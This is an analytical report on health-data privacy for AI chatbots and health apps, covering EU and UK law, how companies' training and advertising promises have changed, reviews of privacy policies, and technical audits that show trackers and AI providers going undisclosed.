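A company that processes health data needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9. For ordinary data, companies often rely on their contract with the user or on "legitimate interests", which means weighing the company's interests against the user's. Neither is among the Article 9 exceptions. A hospital that runs a chatbot can use the exception for care under a professional bound by secrecy, but a company that runs a consumer chatbot normally can't, so in practice it needs the user's explicit consent.

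Explicit consent requires a clear statement, so typing a symptom is probably not enough. Consent must also be specific, so a user who agrees to the use of their data to get an answer has not agreed to its use for training or advertising. Users must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, although withdrawal has little effect on a model that has already learned from the text. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* similarly calls the right to object largely theoretical after training.

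Article 5 limits how much data a company may collect, what it may use the data for and how long it may keep it. These limits fit badly with products that become more useful as they collect more. Christakis found that the five health products of early 2026 aim to collect as much health data as possible from as many sources as possible, and that only Perplexity had published any retention periods, which were partial. Article 25 also requires default settings to limit processing to what is necessary. In July, ChatGPT asked by default before using connected records. Since September, according to OpenAI, new connections have followed the user's general plugin setting, which is "Allow low-risk actions" unless the user changes it. If that setting lets ChatGPT read records without asking, as the names of the options suggest, it would be hard to defend in the EU as a default for health data.

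Article 13 requires the company to tell users, when it collects their data, why it wants the data, how long it will keep it and who will receive it. A privacy notice may list categories of recipient, such as "analytics providers". Users who ask for a copy of their data under Article 15 are entitled to the recipients' names, as the Court of Justice held in 2023 in a case about the Austrian postal service. Audits have found that many apps do not list the categories correctly.

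Article 32's security duty is flexible, like HIPAA's current Security Rule. Measures must suit the risk, with encryption and regular testing given as examples. Health data raises the risk, so a regulator would expect stronger security from a therapy app than from a recipe app.

The GDPR requires much faster notice of breaches than US law does. Under Article 33, a controller must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It can send the details in stages. Article 34 requires it to tell the people affected "without undue delay" if the risk to them is high, unless encryption has made the data unreadable to whoever took it. HIPAA allows up to 60 days for both. The US Federal Trade Commission's breach rule is broader in one respect, because the GDPR defines a breach as a failure of security. A period tracker that deliberately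 sends cycle data to an advertising firm has therefore probably broken Articles 6 and 9 of the GDPR without triggering a breach notice under it.

Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk, and lists large-scale processing of special-category data as an example. The company must describe the planned processing, explain why it is necessary, and set out the risks and its measures against them. If the risk remains high, the company must consult the regulator before starting. Companies do not have to publish the assessment, so users rarely see one.

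The maximum fine depends on the article breached. Breaking Articles 5, 6, 9 or 13 can cost up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ceiling for Articles 25 and 32 to 35 is €10 million or 2%. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €400 million for using health data without an exception, and up to €200 million for poor security. Actual fines are usually far lower. Individuals can also claim compensation, including for distress, and the pharmacy judgment lets countries allow competitors to sue.

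### The lab report in Lyon

Suppose the woman with the positive chlamydia test lived in Lyon instead of Seattle. She can't connect her hospital's records to ChatGPT, so she photographs the letter and uploads it.

The GDPR covers the result both at the hospital and after she gives a copy to the chatbot company. The company needs her explicit consent, must tell her who will receive the result, and must give her a copy of her data or delete it on request. If thieves copied the result, the company would have to notify the regulator within 72 hours and, because the subject is sensitive, would almost certainly have to notify her too. If the company sent the result to an advertiser without her consent, she could complain to the French data protection authority. OpenAI serves EU users through an Irish company, so the Irish authority would lead the investigation. She could also sue for distress, without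 showing the injury to "business or property" that Washington's act requires. She would have the same rights if she typed the result into a therapy app, whether or not the app could draw on other sources.

It is less clear whether the GDPR allows OpenAI to train on her chat. OpenAI promises not to train on connected records, but she has none, so her general training setting applies. The Court of Justice held in 2019 that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent, so a setting that is on by default would not count as explicit consent, and no other exception clearly fits. OpenAI says it trains its models not to retain personal information from chats. That lowers the risk to her, but OpenAI would still need an Article 9 exception to train on the chat.

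A user's data still passes through the same companies, which keep the same copies. Regulators mostly act after a complaint or a breach, often years later.

### Device law, the AI Act and the Health Data Space

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. The maker's labels, instructions and advertising all count as evidence of that intention. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually falls into class IIa or higher, which means an independent body must assess it before sale. This is why companies describe their chatbots carefully. OpenAI says Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", although it also offers to explain lab results. Such a disclaimer does not settle whether software is a medical device if the rest of its marketing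 suggests a medical purpose.

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, logging and human oversight. High-risk systems include AI that needs an independent assessment under medical device law and stand-alone software for emergency patient triage. These duties have not started. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending regulation delayed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. The business federation FEDIL lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties mostly do not apply to a general chatbot that is neither a device nor a triage tool, but since August 2026 its provider has had to make clear to users that they are talking to an AI system.

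The European Health Data Space is a 2025 regulation that will give patients the right to access their records electronically, in a common format across the EU. It starts to apply in March 2027, but patient summaries and electronic prescriptions are not due until March 2029, and lab results, medical images and discharge reports not until March 2031. The woman in Lyon would therefore wait more than four years for the kind of standard access to lab results that American chatbot companies already rely on.

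The regulation also governs the reuse of health data for research and policy. Researchers will need a permit from a public body, and uses such as advertising are banned. Christakis worries that a private chatbot company could gather similar data with users' consent and learn much the same things without a permit. That is a fair concern, though the regulation also lets researchers request data from wellness apps, so some private collections will be available to researchers through the same system.

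### Why the early 2026 products left out Europe

OpenAI excluded Europeans from its January waitlist for ChatGPT Health. Pye (2026) wrote in *ChatGPT Health*, a report for British doctors, that OpenAI had confirmed that access in the UK and the EU would wait for additional compliance measures. The company did not publicly say which ones. The German technology site heise, in its own *ChatGPT Health*, pointed to the GDPR's rules on special-category data.

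Christakis thinks companies could have avoided excluding Europeans by launching the privacy protections everywhere and adding the connections to records and apps later, where the law allowed. Christakis argues that only the connections face legal hurdles in Europe, under Article 9, device law and probably the AI Act's high-risk rules. Adding the protections to conversations that Europeans already have would bring a chatbot closer to complying with the GDPR. Because companies sold the protections and connections as one product, Europeans could not use the most protective version, even though they have the strongest data protection law.

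No EU law seems to prevent a company from promising not to train on health conversations. Article 9 of the GDPR applies even before a user connects a medical record. After the pharmacy judgment, typed symptoms are plainly health data, so a chatbot that answers Europeans' health questions already needs an exception for them. Connecting a record makes this duty more visible and greatly increases the amount of data. The fact that the duty exists without a connection strengthens the case for offering the protections, and weakens the idea that companies could avoid Article 9 by leaving connections out.

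The bundling argument also explains less about OpenAI's January launch than it seems to. OpenAI accepted users in many countries where they could not connect medical records, so record connection cannot be why that version excluded Europeans. The reason might have been the link to Apple Health or the health space itself. Under device law, a company's own description of its product matters, and a space called "Health" that offers to explain test results looks more like a medical product than a general chatbot does. Pye (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* that the product could face this problem in Britain.

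A company could probably avoid it by offering the protections without the medical branding, for example as a private mode for any sensitive subject, similar to the "sealed mode" Christakis proposes. Because the user would choose the mode, the company would not have to scan messages for health questions, which itself uses health data. The main obstacle would then be commercial, since the company would give up training data and possibly advertising income from some of the most personal conversations on its service.

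OpenAI's July redesign has somewhat narrowed the European complaint, because an American who connects no records now gets no more protection than a European does. Christakis suggests trials in Europe through the AI Act's "regulatory sandboxes", which let companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Sandboxes could help with the record connections, but a company can stop training on health questions without one.

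### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The GDPR may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. One amendment would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information might not count as personal for a company that could not identify the person, even if others could. Another would have extended the deadline for reporting breaches from 72 to 96 hours and limited reports to high-risk cases.

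Member states resisted the new definition early on. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the definition's removal from a Council draft, along with changes to the rules on automated decisions. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position keeps the existing definition. It also allows the use of sensitive data to train AI models, subject to safeguards.

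For health chatbots, the provision on sensitive data matters most. The Commission's version would add an exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI. Companies would have to try to avoid collecting special-category data and remove any they found, or keep it out of the model's replies if removal took disproportionate effort. The exception was meant for health details that turn up by accident in large collections of text. It fits poorly with a chatbot that invites users to describe their symptoms, but a company might still try to rely on it for conversations in a general chatbot. The privacy group noyb, in *AI*, calls the member states' version "digital expropriation". Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, concludes that the member states' version weakens data protection to make room for AI training. The Council of the EU, in *Digital rulebook* (2026), presents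 the changes as simplification.

None of this is law yet, so the existing articles, including the 72-hour deadline, still apply. The European Parliament has to agree its position before the two sides can negotiate a final text, and its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. In December, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament's talks had paused after a split inside its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party.

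### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. The rules on explicit consent, data recipients and 72-hour breach notice are largely the same, and the maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The definition of health data could turn out narrower in the UK. British courts may take the EU pharmacy ruling into account but are not bound by it, because it dates from after 2020. The UK regulator's guidance on inferred data also gives weight to whether an organisation draws the inference deliberately. A British shop that sells hay fever tablets without profiling its customers may have a defence that a German one lacks. A chatbot that saves "may have diabetes" to a user's memory probably has no such defence, because the inference is deliberate.

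The AI Act and the Health Data Space do not apply to companies serving only British users. Medical device law does apply, but Great Britain still uses rules based on older EU directives, which let makers certify more software themselves. In principle, this should make it easier to launch a health chatbot in Britain than in the EU, but OpenAI excluded both from its January launch.

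## What privacy policies and product terms say

The easiest evidence to collect about a health app is its privacy policy, sign-up screens and settings menu. Researchers usually choose a sample of apps and have one or two people answer a checklist of mostly yes-or-no questions about each. They do not need the company's cooperation, but they learn only what the company discloses and which choices it offers. The results also depend a good deal on what each checklist counts.

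### Twelve chatbot apps at sign-up and in use

Yener, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can I Trust This Chatbot?*, reviewed health chatbots in Apple's and Google's American app stores. They searched each store for three phrases, including "AI healthcare", and took the first 20 results each time, because few people scroll further. Of the 120 results, 11 were health chatbots available in both stores with at least 5,000 downloads. They added a medical chatbot that runs inside ChatGPT. The final 12 included the therapy chatbots Wysa and Youper and the symptom checker Ada. For each app, a researcher opened an account, asked health questions, explored the settings for at least 20 minutes and read the privacy policy.

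Six of the 12 apps showed no privacy policy at sign-up, and only two let users refuse data sharing at that point. Seven required an email address, and three asked permission to track users across other apps and websites. During use, seven apps let users limit or turn off data collection, and eight let them see the health records they had entered, but only three let them download their health information. One offered two-step verification.

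Some apps also invited users to upload lab results or visit summaries. These documents usually include the patient's date of birth, so an app can collect it without asking for it.

Eleven of the policies gave a reason for collecting data, but only four described how the company handled health data, and none clearly explained what would happen after a breach. Yener and colleagues find this worrying because they think the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule covers most of these apps. It may cover fewer, since some of the apps may not be able to draw data from more than one source. Where the rule applies, the company has to notify users of a breach whether or not its policy mentions breaches.

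The finding that only one app claimed to follow HIPAA is harder to interpret. HIPAA probably does not cover most of these apps, and a company that advertises compliance with a law that does not apply to it may mislead users more than one that does not mention HIPAA. Five policies also did not mention the GDPR, but the researchers used the apps from the United States and could not check what a user in Europe would have seen.

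These numbers are small, so one changed answer moves a percentage by eight points. Two researchers tested the checklist on the same app and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They resolved their differences, then divided up the remaining apps, so only one person judged each.

### Sharing with other companies

Larger samples of apps without a chatbot show that sharing is common and that companies often disclose it. *Smartphone Apps for Cardiovascular and Mental Health Care* (Singh, Herpertz and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 heart apps with 48 mental-health apps of similar price and platform. The mental-health apps were mostly mood trackers and journals. Thirty of the heart apps and 28 of the mental-health apps shared users' health information with third parties, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Six heart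 apps and five mental-health apps had no privacy policy. The six heart apps were still being maintained, since the study included only heart apps updated in the previous 90 days.

Recording only whether an app shares data with third parties does not distinguish a firm that stores its backups from an advertising network. *An evaluation of menstrual health apps' functionality, inclusiveness, and health education information* (Bucher, Sharkey et al., 2025) gives more detail on 14 period trackers. All 14 had a privacy policy, and ten shared user data with third parties. Eight shared non-identifying information, such as device type, and five shared identifying details, such as name and age; some did both. One shared users' location with third parties, and two would give it to law enforcement under a subpoena. Only Flo offered an anonymous mode.

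Bucher's team also ranked the apps on a 59-point scale, but only three points are for privacy, one for a password lock and two for a policy that is easy to find. An app could earn all three while sending its users' names to advertisers, so the ranking is of little use to someone choosing an app for its privacy.

In the largest of the reviews, *Quality and Privacy Policy Compliance of Mental Health Care Apps in China*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of 115 mental-health apps in spring 2025 against 61 indicators from a Chinese national standard on personal information. The average score was 61%, but 24 apps scored below 40%. In 103 policies, companies described what they shared, why, and with what kinds of recipient. Only 64 policies explained the security measures taken before sharing, and only 37 marked sensitive information prominently, as the standard requires.

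All 115 apps had a privacy policy, partly because the researchers had already excluded 31 apps whose policies they could not open. The situation on the Chinese app stores is therefore somewhat worse than the scores suggest.

### Retention and deletion

Companies disclose much less about how long they keep data than about why they collect it. Five of the 12 chatbot apps in Yener's study disclosed how long they would store data. In the Chinese sample, 74 companies claimed to keep data only for as long as the law allowed, but just 23 of them specified the period, so users of the other 51 would need to know the law to work out the limit.

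The policies were stronger on deletion, but they rarely covered copies held by other companies. Ninety-three of the 115 Chinese policies recognised a right to delete an account, and in 90 the company promised to destroy or anonymise the data afterwards. Only two companies promised to tell third parties, such as analytics firms and cloud services, to delete their copies too, although 103 of the policies described sharing data. Some policies had a heading for the right to deletion with no text under it.

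Getting a copy of one's data is harder still. Nineteen of the Chinese policies mentioned this right and 18 explained how to use it.

Chinese companies described how they would notify users after a security incident in 74 of their policies, while none of the 12 American chatbot apps did. This is probably because the Chinese standard specifies what a policy should contain. However, only 24 of the 115 companies explicitly accepted legal responsibility for such incidents.

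*Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth* (Sobowale, Humphrey and Zhao, 2025) tested Replika, Snapchat's My AI, and the most popular therapist or psychologist character on each of PolyBuzz, Character.AI and CHAI. Three raters posed as a high-school student with social anxiety and a college student with depression, and scored each chatbot on 41 items. The platforms did not always specify whether users could permanently delete their data, and their policies did not clearly explain how they used and encrypted conversations.

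The privacy items earned 65 of 129 possible points (50%). This is weaker evidence than the number of points makes it look, because the raters evaluated each chatbot four times and so were largely rescoring the same five platforms' policies.

Sobowale's team also points out that a chatbot's name can be sensitive. They tested a Character.AI character called "Psychologist", which had been used in 176 million conversations. A leaked list of which users had talked to which characters would reveal who had been looking for psychological help, even if it included none of their messages.

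### Can users understand the policies?

Six of the 12 chatbot apps put their privacy policy within three steps of the main screen. Of the 115 Chinese apps, 104 showed a notice about the policy at log-in, but only 85 made users click to confirm or showed a separate pop-up.

The policies are also hard to read. Sobowale's team gave the therapy chatbots lower scores because their policies require a high level of schooling to understand, which is a particular problem for services that teenagers use. The researchers recommend policies that a sixth-grader (aged about 11 or 12) could follow, with a short summary at the top. In the Chinese study, 39 of the 115 policies lacked a clear structure with a table of contents.

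Users who skip the privacy policy can look at the privacy label in the app store, which summarises what an app collects, but the label does not always match the policy. Zadushlivy, Biviji and Williams (2025), in *Exploration of Reproductive Health Apps' Data Privacy Policies*, examined four period trackers in 2023 and found that Flo's privacy label in Apple's App Store listed different data from its policy. The label for Stardust, a smaller American app, matched its policy more closely. Developers supply the information for these labels, so a mismatch means that the company has described its own practice in two different ways.

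The same study rated each app's privacy and security out of 5. Stardust scored 4.5, Clue and Flo 3.5, and Period Tracker by GP Apps 2. The researchers wanted to compare American apps with apps under European law, but the highest and lowest scores both went to American apps, and two apps in each group are too few to show the law's effect. The totals are also hard to interpret because they don't match the averages of the six part-scores. Stardust's part-scores average 3.8, including the lowest possible mark for telling users about breaches. Clue's average 2.8, which would put it clearly behind Flo.

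Stardust scored highly largely because the company says its app uses end-to-end encryption, which would prevent even the company from reading users' entries. The researchers did not test this claim.

### Five health products compared

The big technology companies' health products have clearer terms than most small apps, but the gaps are in similar places. Christakis compared the products that OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Perplexity launched in early 2026 on 16 dimensions. The yardstick was "sealed mode", Christakis's own proposal for a protected type of conversation. It has six parts:

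- no training on the conversation
- no advertising based on it
- a memory separate from other chats
- strict limits on how long the company keeps it
- as little human review as possible
- encryption that restricts the company's own access

None of the five products met the full standard, which no company had set out to meet. The individual gaps matter even if one doesn't accept the whole standard. Besides the vague limits on human access and the mostly missing retention periods already mentioned, no company had published a detailed description of its security or let an independent body verify it, so users have to trust that each company keeps its promises.

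Christakis also found no way to move health data from one of these products to another. Someone who has linked years of records and watch readings to one product would have to start again elsewhere, so they may stay even if the terms get worse. Most of the products require users to be adults, but the companies' public materials do not show that all of them check ages strictly.

The companies also have commercial reasons to revise their terms. Amazon can direct users of its Health AI to its own clinics and pharmacy. OpenAI sells advertising on ChatGPT, while Anthropic and Perplexity offer their health features only to paying customers. Christakis asks whether a company will keep the promises it made to win trust at launch once it needs to earn money from the product.

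### "Not used to train our foundation models"

According to Christakis, all five companies promised, in nearly the same words, not to train foundation models on users' health chats. A foundation model is a large general model, such as GPT, on which a company builds many products. The promise covers what probably alarms people most, which is a company feeding someone's account of a miscarriage into a model that millions of other people will use. But it does not cover using the chats to test a model, reading them, or training the smaller models that a company may run for narrower jobs.

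| What the company might do with a health conversation | Would it break the promise? |
|---|---|
| Add the text to the training data for its next general model | Yes |
| Use the text to adjust its current general model | Yes, on any ordinary reading |
| Train a small separate model, such as a filter that detects self-harm | Probably not |
| Train on patterns drawn from many conversations, without names | Unclear; Christakis found that Amazon describes doing this |
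| Run a new model on old conversations to see whether its answers improve | No |
| Let staff or contractors read samples | No |
| Count how many users ask about a drug, and plan products around the answer | No |
| Use the text to choose advertisements | No |
| Hand the text to a court or an outside contractor | No |
| Keep the text for ten years | No |

The table shows only how few uses the training promise rules out by itself. A company can rule out others elsewhere in its terms. OpenAI, for example, promises not to sell personal data and not to target advertisements using synced records. Amazon's terms show the limits of the training promise most clearly. The company promises not to train its foundation models on health data, but it also describes training on "abstracted patterns without directly identifying information." Both statements can be true, but few users who read one would guess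 the other.

The promise also depends on what counts as health data, and OpenAI has changed that definition twice. In January, the promise covered all chats, files and memories in the health space, whether or not the user had connected a record. In July, OpenAI changed it to cover connected data and the conversations that used it.

By November, OpenAI had narrowed its promise not to train on health data to the records themselves. Under its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), the user's general training setting applies to conversations that refer to synced data and to "content derived from it". OpenAI says this is to make ChatGPT "a more capable health assistant".

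Suppose a user connects a hospital account and asks about diabetes, and ChatGPT replies that their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, has risen from 6.1% to 6.9% since spring. Under the July terms, OpenAI would not train its foundation models on either the lab file or the reply. Under the November terms, it excludes only the lab file. It may train on the reply, which contains the same two numbers, and on whatever the user wrote about their weight or family, unless the user has turned off "Improve the model for everyone" in settings. The records themselves are still excluded from training, but the most useful parts of them tend to end up in the conversation.

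The November notice also makes a narrower promise about advertising. In July OpenAI ruled out targeting advertisements with connected data or with conversations that used it, but the November promise mentions only the synced data. The notice therefore no longer rules out using those conversations for advertising, though this does not show that OpenAI does so.

A user who wants the July protection back can turn off the setting, but this also keeps their non-health chats out of training. OpenAI's instructions list no separate switch for health conversations. People who used the January version keep their old chats in a separate project, and its memories are still not used in their other chats.

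NiaHealth, whose connector sends users' health information to ChatGPT or Claude, warns that its own privacy policy stops applying once the data arrives. The chatbot company may then train on the information, depending on the user's account type and settings, which NiaHealth makes users responsible for checking. Users therefore can't tell from NiaHealth's policy alone what will happen to their results.

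### When the terms change

Anyone who connected their records because of OpenAI's July announcement was under weaker terms within four months. OpenAI reserves the right to update its notice and promises to publish each new version with its date. It "may" also email or notify users if the changes are material. The notice does not state whether the weaker wording applies to conversations from when the July promise was in force. If the weaker wording does apply to them, the FTC's objection to weakening the terms for data already held could apply.

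The terms of small apps can be blunter. Lin and colleagues quote the policy of one Chinese app, A Psychological Helper, under which new terms replace the old ones immediately and without separate notice. Because policies can change this way, reviews of them go out of date quickly. Most of the reviews above were published in 2025, but Bucher's team collected its data in 2022 and 2023, Zadushlivy's in 2023 and Sobowale's in 2024. Their counts show how common certain gaps were at the time, but anyone deciding whether to use Flo or Replika today would need to read the current policy.

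Even an up-to-date score can mislead, because most checklists reward companies for describing what they do. A developer can earn the mark for disclosing recipients by stating that it sends users' names to three advertising firms, while one that collects almost nothing and says so in two sentences will lose marks for leaving out retention periods and complaint procedures. In the Chinese study, apps with fuller policies also tended to be better overall, with a correlation of 0.35. This may be because careful developers do both things well, or because larger companies can afford both designers and lawyers. Neither explanation shows that the data is safer, and Lin's team acknowledges that it measured conformity with a standard, not how well the apps protect users.

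Researchers can test some promises easily by asking companies to keep them. Lin's team cites a German study in which researchers emailed app providers to request deletion of personal information, and the providers complied with only slightly more than half of the requests. Undisclosed sharing is harder to detect this way because users cannot ask about a recipient they have never heard of, so researchers have to examine the app itself.

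## Technical audits of what apps do

In a technical audit, researchers compare a company's privacy policy with what its app does. They examine the app's code, run it on a phone they control and record where it sends data. Recent audits of health apps all found a disclosure gap, a difference between what an app does with data and what the company discloses, although some of the headline figures probably overstate its size.

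### How an audit works

In *What's On Your Mind?* (2026), Georgiou, Lu and colleagues audited 25 Android therapy and life-coaching apps in the summer of 2026, including the AI companion Replika, the therapy chatbot Wysa and the meditation app Headspace. They searched the US Google Play store for terms such as "therapy" and "counseling" and kept apps with at least 10,000 downloads.

The first step was static analysis, which means examining an app's code and settings without running it. Anyone can unpack an Android app with free software. It contains a manifest, where the developer must list every permission the app may use, such as access to the camera. Androguard extracted these permissions, and another tool, MobSF, compared the names of each app's code packages with the signatures of 432 known trackers. A match shows that the app contains a tracker's code, but not that the code ever runs.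 MobSF can also miss a tracker if its package names have been scrambled.

The second step was dynamic analysis, which means running an app and recording what it does. On a Samsung phone, the researchers signed in to each app, started conversations, filled in mood check-ins and wrote journal entries. Five apps required an access code from an employer, clinic or other organisation, so the team could fully test only 20.

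Apps encrypt most of their traffic, so the researchers routed the phone's connections through a proxy, a program that decrypts each request, records it and passes it on. This works only if the app accepts the proxy's security certificate. Many apps accept only one particular certificate, a practice called certificate pinning, which protects against eavesdroppers but also blocks auditors. Georgiou's team tried to get around such checks by modifying the apps, and succeeded with eight of the 20. For the other 12, they could see which servers an app contacted but not what it sent.

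To trace where a user's text goes, the researchers entered a distinctive phrase, "PURPLE-CANARY-1234", and searched the recorded traffic for it. Nobody else would type this phrase by accident, so any company whose server receives it has received the user's text.

Finally, to compare the apps with their policies, two researchers answered five yes-or-no questions about each of 24 policies (two of the apps share one). They agreed on 110 of the 120 answers and settled the rest by rereading the text. Two AI models answered the same questions and differed from the final human answers in 7 of 240 cases. Misread policies are therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap the researchers found.

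### The disclosure gap in 25 therapy and coaching apps

| What the researchers looked for | Found | Disclosed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trackers in the app's code | 127 | 19 named in the policy | 15% |
| Camera and microphone permissions | 33 | 20 covered by the policy | 61% |
| Policies that mention outside AI processing | 14 | 5 name the provider | 36% |

Every app contained at least one tracker. The 127 in the table are 36 different trackers, each counted once for every app that contained it. Limbic, a chatbot that assesses patients before they see a clinician, had two trackers and was the only app whose policy named them all. The developer of the mood diary MindDoc named four of its five. Talkie, an AI-companion app with more than 10 million downloads, contained 21 trackers, and its policy named none.

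The 15% figure measures whether developers name their trackers, which the law does not clearly require. Article 13 of the GDPR lets a company list categories of recipient, so a policy that mentions only "analytics providers" may be lawful and still score zero on this measure. Georgiou and colleagues respond that, under EU guidance, companies should name recipients in most cases and otherwise make the categories as specific as possible. Their point is fair for apps with many trackers. Seven of the 20 apps they ran contained at least three trackers and had policies with only generic wording.

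Trackers also differ in how much they reveal. Crashlytics and Sentry, two of the common trackers, mainly help developers find out why an app failed. They make up 26 of the 127 instances. Facebook's login and sharing tools count as separate trackers and appear nine times each, so an app that uses both adds two to the total.

The results from running the apps are more worrying. All 20 apps that were run contacted at least one tracker's server, and 14 contacted a firm that sells advertising or measures which ads lead people to install an app. Facebook's code was in nine of the 25 apps, and six of those nine did not mention Facebook in their policies. Android gives each phone an advertising identifier that many apps can read, so a company with code in both a shopping app and a therapy app can work out that the same person uses both. The researchers did not check which identifiers each tracker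 received, so they showed only that this linking was possible.

Nine of the 20 apps asked mental-health screening questions before the user had created an account, and four assured users at the start that their information was private. Aura, a meditation app, told users that it would not share their answers, but it contained 11 trackers and its policy named only one of them. Georgiou and colleagues think the apps' behaviour contradicts many of these promises. The two are hard to reconcile, but the audit recorded which companies Aura contacted, not whether it sent users' answers to those companies.

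The firms that supply trackers publish what the trackers do, so developers cannot easily claim that they had no way of knowing. Google's terms require developers to disclose their use of Google Analytics, and Meta and AppsFlyer, a marketing firm, have similar requirements. A developer who leaves these trackers out of a privacy policy may be breaking a contract as well as misleading users.

### Permissions and the developers' replies

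Twenty-one apps declared that they might use the camera, the microphone or both, and the policies of 11 left out at least one of these permissions. Twelve of the 21 had an obvious use for them, such as video therapy or voice journals. Most of those 12 disclosed the permissions in full, but the policy of Rosebud, a journaling app that records voice entries, mentioned neither audio nor the camera. Seven apps had no clear use for a permission and did not disclose it.

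Georgiou's team wrote to the developers of all 25 apps on 15 November 2026, and three had replied by 19 November. Limbic's developer said that its app never uses the microphone or asks users for access to it. A customer-support component from another company, Intercom, had added the permission automatically when the developer built the app. Limbic promised to remove the permission. The company behind Noah, an AI therapist, said that the app did not use the camera or the activity sensor, and that it had asked its developers to correct the policy and the list of permissions.

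These replies suggest that part of the permission gap comes from carelessness rather than secret recording. The researchers counted declared permissions because they held that a policy should cover what an app is able to do. That rule is reasonable for permissions an app might ask a user to grant, but in Limbic's case it flagged a permission no user would ever have encountered.

The third reply came from the developer of Hapday, a life-coaching app with seven trackers, who accepted that the app's policy should have named them. The developer updated the policy on 18 November to list the app's analytics services and AI providers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

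Georgiou and colleagues do not accuse any developer of deliberate wrongdoing. An audit can show that an app contacted an advertising firm and that its privacy policy didn't mention this, but not why. The developer may have concealed the contact, copied the policy from elsewhere, or used a component that nobody checked.

### Outside AI providers

In 14 of the policies, developers disclosed that outside AI companies process user data. Five of these policies named the companies (Rosebud's names OpenAI, Anthropic and Groq), and the other nine used phrases such as "AI services". The policies of three apps built around an AI chatbot (Talkie, Ash and Neurofit) did not mention outside AI processing. Their developers may run their own models, but an audit of the phone cannot show whether they do, because the company's server normally passes the text to the model provider, where auditors cannot see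 it.

Apps occasionally reveal which AI models they use. Rosebud's app downloaded a file listing its models, which included Google's Gemma. Rosebud's policy does not list Google as a provider. The policy may still be accurate, since Google lets other companies run Gemma on their own servers, and the file does not show that Google received any journal entries.

### What the marked phrase showed, and the Rocky case

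The researchers typed the marked phrase into 12 apps but could read the traffic of only five: 7 Cups, Noah, Rocky, Rosebud and Talkie. All five sent the phrase to the app company's own servers, but the researchers could not see where it went from there. They did not report the phrase reaching a tracker, but five apps are too few to show that this doesn't happen.

The most specific finding concerned Rocky, an AI life coach app with more than 100,000 downloads. When the app reads its coach's messages aloud, it sends the text of each one straight from the phone to Polly, Amazon's speech service, and stores the audio on Amazon's servers under a file name that contains the spoken sentence. Rocky's policy mentions neither Amazon nor speech synthesis.

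Amazon receives the coach's text but not the user's, though a coach replying to someone who has written about a divorce will usually mention the divorce. Georgiou and colleagues describe the text as sent "in cleartext". The address they give for the service uses an encrypted connection, so this presumably means that Amazon can read the text, not that a stranger on the same Wi-Fi could.

Rocky's app also contained a permanent access key to the developer's Amazon cloud account, which it used to sign requests to Polly. Anyone who unpacked the app could have copied the key. The researchers did not use it, so they could not tell whether its permissions would let a thief only generate speech at Rocky's expense or also open the stored audio. They advised the developer to cancel the key and issue short-lived ones instead. Rocky was not among the three developers who had replied by 19 November.

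MobSF also gives each app a security score out of 100, based on a weighted count of the tool's warnings. Rocky's score of 56 tied for the highest of the 25 apps, even though the app contained a working cloud key. Georgiou's team rightly declined to treat the score as a measure of security.

### Chatbot websites that pass on the conversation

Two studies of websites recorded trackers receiving users' own words, which researchers mostly could not observe in the phone audits. Websites are easier to examine because researchers can read the requests a browser sends without having to defeat certificate pinning.

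Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots. Seventeen sent some information to at least one outside company. Fifteen sent the address or identifying number of the conversation, and most did not send the text itself. But Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent the question and readable parts of the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a "session replay" service that records what appears on a page so that the site's owner can watch how people use it. All three companies named some outside recipients in their policies but left out Clarity.

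Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai contacted no outside company. This is less reassuring for Gemini and Meta AI, because Google and Meta have their own analytics and advertising businesses. Gemini sent the page title, which contained words from the question, to Google Analytics. The researchers did not count Google Analytics as a third party, since Google owns both services.

In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) tested 42 chatbot websites in May 2026. They opened several conversations on each site and moved between them. Twenty-one sites sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent the user's full message.

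Chatbot sites expose health information to trackers mostly because of a default setting. Google Analytics and similar tools automatically collect the title of every page a visitor opens. A chatbot site usually gives each conversation its own page, with a title that summarises what the user asked, so these tools can collect a summary of someone's symptoms. One site, You.com, put the whole message in the page address, which advertising tools also collect.

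Some trackers could link the topic of a conversation to the user. Of the 13 general chatbots that sent conversation titles or messages, 11 also sent the user's email address to a tracker. For eight of those 11, the same company received both the email address and the titles or messages.

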